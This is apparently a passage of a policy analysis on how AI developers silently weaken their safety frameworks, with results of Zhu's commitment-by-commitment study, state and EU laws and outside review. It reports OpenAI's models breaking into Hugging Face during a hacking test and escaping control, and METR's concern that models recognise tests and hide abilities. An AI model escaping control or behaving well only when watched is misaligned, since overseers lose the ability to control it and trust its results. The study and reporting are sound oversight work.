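Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Only seven developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Their frameworks form 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu compared 12 of these pairs one commitment at a time.

A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Zhu looked for each of the older version's commitments in the newer version and labelled it retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated (moved to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations). Zhu then added the commitments that appeared only in the newer version, for a total of 710 entries. Developers had materially changed 306 of the roughly 540 older commitments, or about 57%.

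The study counts only material changes, which alter the substance of a commitment, such as its scope, strength or consequence. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" also counts, because the list defines the commitment's scope, but dropping an item after "for example" leaves the rule unchanged and does not count.

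For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision (a changelog, blog post or marked-up copy) would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

| Label | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | What changed, and in which direction | Meta reported changing its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
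| Partly announced | Which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" after doubling the maximum time between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve |
| Silent | Nothing about this change | OpenAI reduced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to a discretionary clause, and none of its 12 changelog items covers this |

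Zhu calculates two rates, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. Zhu labelled 28 of them announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate counts both the silent and the partly announced changes, which gives 58 of 86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only the silent ones, which gives 31%. The strict rate is more useful to someone who relies on the developer's account to learn what it still promises, while the lenient rate suits a reader who is willing to compare the two versions and only needs to know where to look.

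One of the 27 silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2. Another moved Anthropic's plans for security audits into a separate document. Anthropic announced one change to testing only in part. It said it would publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the requirement to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

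Zhu was fairly generous to Anthropic. When Anthropic dropped its promise to delete weights, the study counted the change as announced because the company had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Readers would be unlikely to guess that this phrase covered deleting weights, and Zhu had labelled the change partly announced in an earlier round.

### Main results

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
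|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
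| Microsoft 1 to 2026 edition (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, first to second draft (February 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

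The eight revisions for which companies published an account of what changed contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The overall strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%. Zhu leaves xAI out of these rates because it published no account to compare its changes with. This is reasonable for a measure of how complete an account is, but it leaves out the least open company. If xAI's 88 changes counted as silent, the rates would be 71% and 43%.

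The rates are lower for someone who only wants to know which parts of a framework have changed. Zhu also counted whole sections instead of single commitments, treating a section as announced if the developer had identified any change in it. On this count, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

A longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 to 358, yet Anthropic's strict rate was higher. Developers that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish this. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items in 2026, and their strict rates were 86% and 48%.

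Only a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, fully disclosed what had changed. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu checked the small revision that followed, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries omitted one of these changes and mentioned another without giving its direction. However, a redline marks punctuation fixes as prominently as deleted commitments.

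### Which way the changes go

Across the twelve pairs, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed, or 75%. In nine pairs, most of the changes weakened commitments. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's revision to 3.1 (38%), Meta's in 2026 (46%) and a small xAI revision, in which one of four changed commitments became weaker.

Two choices push the 75% upwards. First, Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a change made it weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Meta's new response to high-risk models was counted this way, even though Meta now wants strong evidence that the mitigations can withstand attack. Leaving out all 54 mixed changes lowers the share to 70%. Second, the study excludes the 173 newly added commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, only 48% of all changes would be weakenings. That figure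 understates the weakening, since a new promise to consider something adds little, but the 75% doesn't mean that the frameworks as a whole have become 75% weaker. Developers have been loosening old commitments while adding many new ones, as Anthropic did when it replaced its pause commitment with Risk Reports.

Developers were also less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers left out both kinds of change about equally often. When they did mention a change, they were more likely to describe it vaguely if it weakened the framework than if it strengthened it.

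Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions with an account. The exception is Anthropic's first revision, where strengthenings were more often silent. Some of the comparisons are very weak. For example, Anthropic strengthened only four commitments in version 3.0, and the two strict rates were 77% and 75%.

Even so, that revision contained the unannounced change most relevant to rollback conditions. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account. A narrower duty to pause training remained until February 2026, but Anthropic had much weakened the original promise 16 months before openly abandoning it.

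### Google DeepMind loses a number

A company can weaken a trigger without appearing to by removing the figure that makes it checkable. Google DeepMind has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Until September 2025, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept the word "substantially" but dropped the example and replaced the dated baseline with "historical rates". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

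The years 2020–2024 were part of the definition, even if "2x" was only an example and its loss therefore immaterial under Zhu's own rule. The company also removed "can", which may matter more than the number, though Zhu's notes on the change don't discuss it. Under the old wording, a model would reach the threshold once it was able to double the pace of research, even if nobody had put it to work yet, whereas the new wording requires it to have sped up progress already.

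The lost figure matters because outsiders can't check whether a threshold that says only "substantially" has been met. METR could tell how close Anthropic was to its AI research threshold only because Anthropic's policy gave a figure, 2.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by a team at the organisation SaferAI, examined the same revision. The team was scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria when Google DeepMind and xAI issued new versions, so it could compare scores before and after. Google DeepMind lost points on several criteria:

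- It had promised that it "will" update its safety cases through further testing, and now wrote that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary.
- It had named three internal councils that oversee the framework, and now referred to an "appropriate governance function".
- It could now take into account how little a release adds to the danger already posed by rivals' models.

Zhu found that Google DeepMind clearly announced none of the 17 weakenings in this revision. However, Zhu's study does not independently confirm the SaferAI team's, because Zhu used some of that team's examples to set the standard for labelling changes.

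The next revision, to version 3.1, is the best example of a developer tightening its framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced warning levels for less extreme risks. It also raised the recommended security for models with dangerous chemical, biological, cyber or manipulation abilities, to protect them better against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It was the first version to list its changes, as version 3.0 had given only the dates of earlier versions.

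Google DeepMind had promised to update the framework at least once a year but now promised only to review it, a change its changelog does not record. The company also dropped an exploratory warning level for models that could undermine human control even while monitored, and it did not restore the "2x" figure. According to Zhu, the company clearly announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened the framework in version 3.1 and none of the six that weakened it.

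### xAI explains nothing

xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. In February 2025 it promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, the SaferAI team found, it wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency had also become something that xAI may do.

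In the June 2026 version of its safety framework, xAI replaced the 50% limit on lying in the MASK test with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. Grok Code Fast 1 had already exceeded that limit. Outsiders can no longer use a test score to prove that xAI has broken the condition.

The SaferAI team cautions that a developer may weaken its published safety framework while strengthening its internal practice, or may have learned that the original commitment was badly designed. Either could be true of xAI, but outsiders cannot tell without an explanation.

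### When the old text is missing

Readers can compare versions only if the old one still exists. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as the spelling of a contributor's name, but Meta's were not. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the framework available in February with a new text still labelled version 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available, and it reworded the trigger for withholding a model.

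Anthropic has kept every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, but not of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's AI safety law. It issued four versions of the framework between December 2025 and July 2026 and published a list of changes, but it withdrew the first three versions from the site that hosted them.

In March 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the December text, an outsider can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Missing versions also make it harder to follow the security audit plans that Anthropic removed from its main policy. Zhu traced them to the compliance document, whose July version describes regular testing and independent review in more general terms, but the public site doesn't show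 what the earlier versions required.

### How far to trust the percentages

Claude, a language model, made the first pass at labelling all 710 entries. Zhu then examined 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. In three repeat runs, Claude disagreed with at least one of the resulting labels on 249 entries, which Zhu reviewed again. Two other Claude models separately labelled a sample of 50 entries. Zhu also designed the labelling rules, and no other person labelled any entries independently.

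The models' labels agreed very well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. On announcements, the two additional models' labels scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's, mostly because of differences in how "announced" was separated from "partly announced".

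These disagreements affect the lenient rate much more than the strict one. After the second round of checks, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced". The finding that developers fail to identify most changes clearly therefore seems fairly solid, but the lenient figure of 30% is much less settled. The most reliable finding is that weakenings far outnumbered strengthenings, which held whoever did the labelling. However, all the models came from Anthropic, so they may share the same mistakes.

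The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has calculated the same rates for airlines' safety manuals or banks' risk policies, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high or normal for any organisation that rewrites a long document and summarises the result.

Every commitment also has equal weight, so Microsoft's longer interval between reviews counts as much as Anthropic's promise to pause. The changes relevant to rollback conditions are those to triggers and to the consequences of a test result. Together they had a strict rate of about 56% and a lenient rate of about 23%, somewhat below the averages for all commitments. Developers were less open about changes to governance, which had a strict rate of 78%. This suggests that the overall figures slightly overstate how often developers leave out changes to rollback conditions, although the categories are too small for a firm comparison.

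The twelve pairs omit some of the revisions whose timing looks most suspicious. Zhu did not trace Anthropic's two revisions in the months before it released Claude Opus 4, including the one that narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch. The pairs also omit Anthropic's July 2026 redefinition of its AI research threshold.

### Whether a weakening follows a trigger

Zhu measured how the texts changed and what developers told readers about the changes. The results can't show that a developer weakened a condition because a model had reached it or because a product had become valuable. The rates could be the same whether a developer loosened its rules at random times or loosened each rule the week before it applied.

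To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would record, for each condition, when a model first reached or approached the trigger, when the developer changed the text, and what the old text would have required at that point. The researcher would then check whether developers weaken conditions with reached or nearby triggers more often than conditions in the same framework with remote ones. If developers weaken both kinds at the same rate, general rewriting is the more likely explanation. To test the effect of commercial success, the researcher would also need dated revenue or user figures, and would compare conditions on successful products with similar conditions on less successful ones.

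Much of this information is public. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, for instance, lists all four versions with their dates, and system cards usually show what a model could do at release. It is harder to find out when a company learned of a test result and when it began drafting the new text. A revision published a week after a trigger may have been in preparation for months.

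Revisions also often fall shortly before a release by chance. If a developer released a major model every two months and revised its framework on random days, nearly a quarter of its revisions would fall within the two weeks before a release. A single edit shortly before a launch is therefore weak evidence of a motive, and a convincing study would need many such edits.

According to Gallagher, xAI exceeded its limit on lying a week after adopting it in August 2025. The limit was still in the December text but had gone by 30 June 2026, ten months after xAI first exceeded it. This timing suggests that xAI may have removed the limit because it was inconvenient, but the dates alone don't show whether xAI singled it out. xAI weakened or removed 23 other commitments in the same revision, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many of those had ever stood in the way of a release.

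## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It also lets them delete a promise from a framework, as long as they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. By 30 June 2026, the law had been in force for six months and xAI had removed the limit on lying from its framework. Zhu found that xAI published no justification.

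SB 53 makes a voluntary condition enforceable but doesn't specify what the condition should be. If the hospital's city passed a similar law, every hospital would have to publish a rule for its triage tool and follow it, or pay a fine. With a 5% limit on misses, the city could fine the directors for leaving the tool on after counting eleven misses among 200 urgent patients, but not if they had raised the limit to 8% a week before the eleventh miss.

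### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law does not require a developer to commit to stopping development or deployment under any circumstances.

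New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's revenue limit and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The state will divide enforcement between its attorney general and a new office in its financial regulator, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

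The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they do this.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
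| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above the same revenue limit whose models someone develops, deploys or operates in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has signed |
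| How it may change the framework | Freely, but it must publish material changes and justify them within 30 days | Freely, but it must publish material changes | Freely, but it must send each update to the EU's AI Office |
| What it must publish or report | The framework; a report with each new model; serious incidents, to the state, within 15 days | The framework; serious incidents, to the state, within 72 hours | The framework, reports on its models and serious incidents, to the AI Office |
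| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The EU code is stricter than the American laws in one way. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. But each signatory defines "acceptable" in its own framework.

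California's maximum fine is small for companies of this size, and probably less than OpenAI spent on computing alone to investigate the Hugging Face incident. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might multiply the fine by counting each model as a separate violation. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

A promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and not in its compliance framework for California, may not be enforceable as part of that framework. Another clause of SB 53 partly closes this gap by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

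### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

Under SB 53, a developer violates the law if its model crosses a threshold and it carries on without the safeguards its framework promised, even if it edits the framework afterwards. Carrying on is not a violation if the developer removes those safeguards from the framework first.

The 30-day limit for publishing changes to a framework gives developers even more leeway. OpenAI took 27 days to get from its first warning about Astra to the model's release. Under the wording of SB 53, a developer in that position could weaken its framework on the first day, release the model, and publish the new text three days after the release. The report that the developer must publish with each new model might reveal the change sooner, because the report has to summarise the steps taken to follow the framework.

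The law may also discourage firm promises, because a developer can be fined for not halting at a precise threshold it committed to, but can hardly breach a commitment to "consider" its options. Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with non-binding goals eight weeks after the law took effect, though it gave other reasons and was already free to drop the promise.

Defenders of this kind of law can reply that having to publish and justify a change may deter a company from making it, especially if it can't think of a respectable reason. The company has to explain to its employees, customers and regulators why it no longer intends to do something it promised, and a false explanation may itself be illegal.

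The law has had some effect on what companies publish. According to Zhu, Anthropic promises in its compliance framework to list and justify changes within 30 days, in almost the same words as the statute. But an explanation can meet the requirement and still omit the most important information, as Anthropic's account of its February rewrite did.

Zhu's figures also show little sign that developers became more open. In the three revisions with a published account that came before SB 53 took effect, developers failed to announce clearly between 56% and 75% of the material changes. In the five that came after, the figure was between 48% and 86%. Including xAI's revisions, the share of changed commitments that became weaker fell from about 78% to about 72%, which could easily be chance. Zhu argues that readers need a list of what changed in a framework before they need a justification, and would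 make such a list compulsory.

xAI's silence is a more basic problem. If the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, as seems likely, and the June text is its framework under the law, it appears to have broken the duty to justify its changes. California has announced no action over it. In fact, no fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had produced no ruling. The reply that publication makes revision costly has therefore had only a weak test, because a company that expects no penalty for saying nothing can avoid the cost.

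### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The break-in by OpenAI's models doesn't fit any of the law's four definitions well.

| Type of incident | How it applies to the break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt |
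| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | No known harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but again without known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations, which KQED cited, covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. But anyone arguing that the incident was reportable would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could contest both claims.

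Even a reportable incident might have stayed secret. The reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. OpenAI told the public about the break-in two days after it began stopping the test runs, which is much more disclosure than SB 53 would have required.

The gap is in the reporting rules. OpenAI still had to comply with its framework in July, and SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

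On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to protect the whole development process against models that try to circumvent internal security.

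This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but the legislature was in the last days of its session and it was unclear whether there was time to pass anything. The proposal also leaves developers as free as before to rewrite their frameworks. The state's yearly review may not help, since SB 53 calls for it to reconsider which models and developers the law covers, but not which incidents developers must report.

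### Investigations under older laws

Because SB 53 offered little help, state officials turned to laws that are not specific to AI. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers. They also demanded that it stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

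This demand resembles a rollback condition, written by outsiders after the event. It was not a court order, and OpenAI kept testing Astra's hacking ability later that month, perhaps because it thought its new controls were good enough. If OpenAI had complied fully, it could not have found out whether Astra met the Critical threshold. Stopping dangerous tests can therefore prevent a framework from working if it relies on those tests to detect its triggers.

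California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He already had an agreement with the company from October 2025, when OpenAI, after long negotiations with his office, turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced concessions that would ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized".

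Under the agreement, a safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. OpenAI made this promise to a regulator in return for his consent, so it can't change the promise just by publishing a new version, as it can with its Preparedness Framework. But the committee decides whether to use the power, and the agreement sets no capability threshold at which it must. It is also unclear how much the state will rely on the agreement in court.

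California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI foundation and the company on 16 November. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

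OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit rests partly on California's unfair competition law, which covers any business practice that another law forbids, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 as part of its case. Under SB 53 a court can only impose a fine for breaking a framework, but under the older laws used in this suit it could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. For someone who wants to enforce a promise to stop, such an order is much more useful than a $1 million fine.

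### What outside reviewers can check

A regulator can only punish breaches it knows about. SB 53 protects employees who report violations. It also requires developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to involve any. Anthropic has let METR review parts of its Risk Reports, though METR's access has varied a great deal.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions.

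Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve, and by November Anthropic was telling investors that it had met its threshold for AI research.

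Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The company's case depends partly on testing its models' behaviour and partly on monitoring what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test produces the same result as a safe one. Monitoring could catch such a model later, but after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

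That last finding supports outside review, since readers of the public report could not have discovered it. But reviewers might not be able to certify compliance with a rollback condition. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that could be proved false. She adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

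In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. By then the model had been on sale for three months, and no rule required Anthropic to do anything in response.

For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR got extensive private data but in exchange could publish much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for the evidence instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't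 sell the models, but outsiders still can't check the finding themselves.

### Moving the decision to the government

Under all these arrangements, the company normally decides whether to release a model, and officials or reviewers respond later. But three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a report in the AI policy publication Transformer. None was law as of 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

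| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm that models do to others, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

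If the government only has the power to block a model, the developer can release it when the evidence is unclear, unless an official can make a case against it. Requiring approval puts the burden on the developer, and the model waits until the developer has made the case for release. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on its own reading of an ambiguous rule. Under an approval system, it would have had to persuade a regulator first, and could not have avoided this by rewriting its framework.

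Like the California DMV when it suspended Cruise, the regulator would lose no revenue by refusing. But it could grant waivers or loosen its own rules, as the White House did with its 2024 conditions for federal agencies. It would also depend on tests with the weaknesses that METR described, although evaluators inside the companies would at least see evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, by which time developers would probably have released several stronger models.

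## Whether a valuable deployment loosens its own conditions

The proposals in Congress would let a regulator block an AI model, so that the company hoping to profit from it would no longer have the last word. The case for them is stronger if commercial success tends to weaken a company's own conditions. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. The more people use and pay for an AI system, the more its operator loses by stopping it.
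2. The organisation that would bear this loss also judges whether the trigger has occurred, and it can change the text of the condition.
3. Changing the text costs the organisation less than stopping, and less than openly breaching the condition.
4. Organisations will therefore tend to change their conditions when those conditions begin to apply.

The first premise is true of most products, but success also works against the conclusion, because a company with more customers has more to lose from a disaster or a scandal. The second premise fits AI developers well but not California's DMV, which lost nothing by suspending Cruise. The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which in turn depends on costs that companies don't publish.

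### What stopping, breaching and revising cost

Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from an AI assistant. It has promised to suspend the assistant for 30 days if tests show that strangers can trick it into revealing customers' data, and they now do. The company expects to lose $50 million if it keeps the assistant running, for example in compensation to customers. Openly breaking its promise would cost another $400 million in lost trust and lawsuits. If it first revises the rule so that no suspension is required, it expects to lose only $20 million instead of that $400 million, mainly through bad publicity.

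| Choice | Lost revenue | Expected harm | Cost of breach or revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for 30 days | $300m | $0 | $0 | $300m |
| Continue in open breach | $0 | $50m | $400m | $450m |
| Revise the rule and continue | $0 | $50m | $20m | $70m |

A company that could not revise its rule would stop, because $300 million is less than $450 million, and the promise would work as intended. If the company can revise the rule, it continues at a cost of $70 million and avoids the large penalty for an open breach, which remains in place.

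The deployment's value matters in this example because $20 million of the cost of revising the rule stays about the same however large the business is. At one-twentieth of the size, stopping would cost $15 million and revising would cost $22.5 million, including $2.5 million of expected harm, so the company would follow its rule. Above 8% of the original size, revising would cost less than stopping. This effect would disappear if customers and the press punished large companies for revisions in proportion to their revenue.

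The length of the suspension also matters. If the rule required only two days, stopping would cost $20 million and revising the rule about $23 million, so even the large company would stop.

### What a law, an outside judge or a public record would change

| Change | Cost of revising and continuing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| A law adds a $1m fine for breaching the rule | $70m | Revises |
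| A law treats a revision after the trigger as a breach | $450m | Stops |
| A law makes the company pay for $300m of expected harm to outsiders | $370m | Stops |
| A new text takes effect only after 30 days | $320m | Stops |
| An outside judge decides whether the trigger occurred | $70m | Revises |
| An outside judge must also approve revisions, and refuses | Not available | Stops |
| A full public record of the revision costs the company another $100m in trust | $170m | Revises |

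The fine doesn't work because it applies only to the option the company has already rejected. California's SB 53 has the same weakness. In the example, a waiting period works only if it is nearly as long as the suspension. A ten-day wait would cost the company $100 million in revenue, but revising would still save it money.

If an outside judge decides only whether the trigger has been met, the company cannot reinterpret the condition but can still revise it. If the judge must also approve revisions and has an even chance of agreeing, the company will still apply. It pays $70 million if the judge agrees and $320 million if the judge refuses, an average of $195 million. But it will have to stop the deployment half the time.

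A public record would change the decision by itself only if it raised the cost of revising the conditions from $20 million to more than $250 million. A changelog seems unlikely to do that, especially as developers clearly announce only about a third of their material changes. A record could still matter in closer cases, or if it led important customers to leave.

### Four ways a rule can lose its force

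The example assumes that managers add up the costs of each option and choose the one with the lowest total. Social scientists have described other ways organisations depart from their rules, some of which don't require this calculation.

**Time inconsistency.** Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can be the best one when a government announces it but not when the time comes to act. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it will not pay for dams there. If people build houses there anyway, building the dams becomes the sensible choice. People foresee this, so they build.

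In the economists' two-period model, people make an early decision, x₁, based partly on the later policy they expect, π₂. By the time the government chooses π₂, x₁ is already fixed, so the government ignores how expecting π₂ influenced it. Choosing the best action at each moment is therefore optimal only if the expected policy doesn't affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ don't affect the result.

For an AI company, x₁ might be a customer's decision whether to keep a backup system. A customer who expects the company to drop its promise to stop won't keep one, which makes stopping more harmful when the trigger is met. Under this mechanism, even competent and well-meaning managers would openly revise the conditions near a trigger. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and a slow procedure for changing them except in emergencies, such as a two-year delay before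 new monetary and fiscal rules took effect.

People who have chosen a course of action may put more into it after it goes badly, partly to justify the original choice, a pattern called escalation of commitment. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which business students played executives who funded research at one of a company's two divisions. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it a little over $9 million.

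The experiment used imaginary money, and real executives are constrained by boards and budgets. But it suggests that the managers who launched an AI system are the wrong people to decide whether to withdraw it. Unlike the argument from value, it predicts that managers will be most stubborn about failing projects.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Vaughan described how engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, widening what they considered normal after each safe return. She called this the "normalisation of deviance", and rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly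 broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

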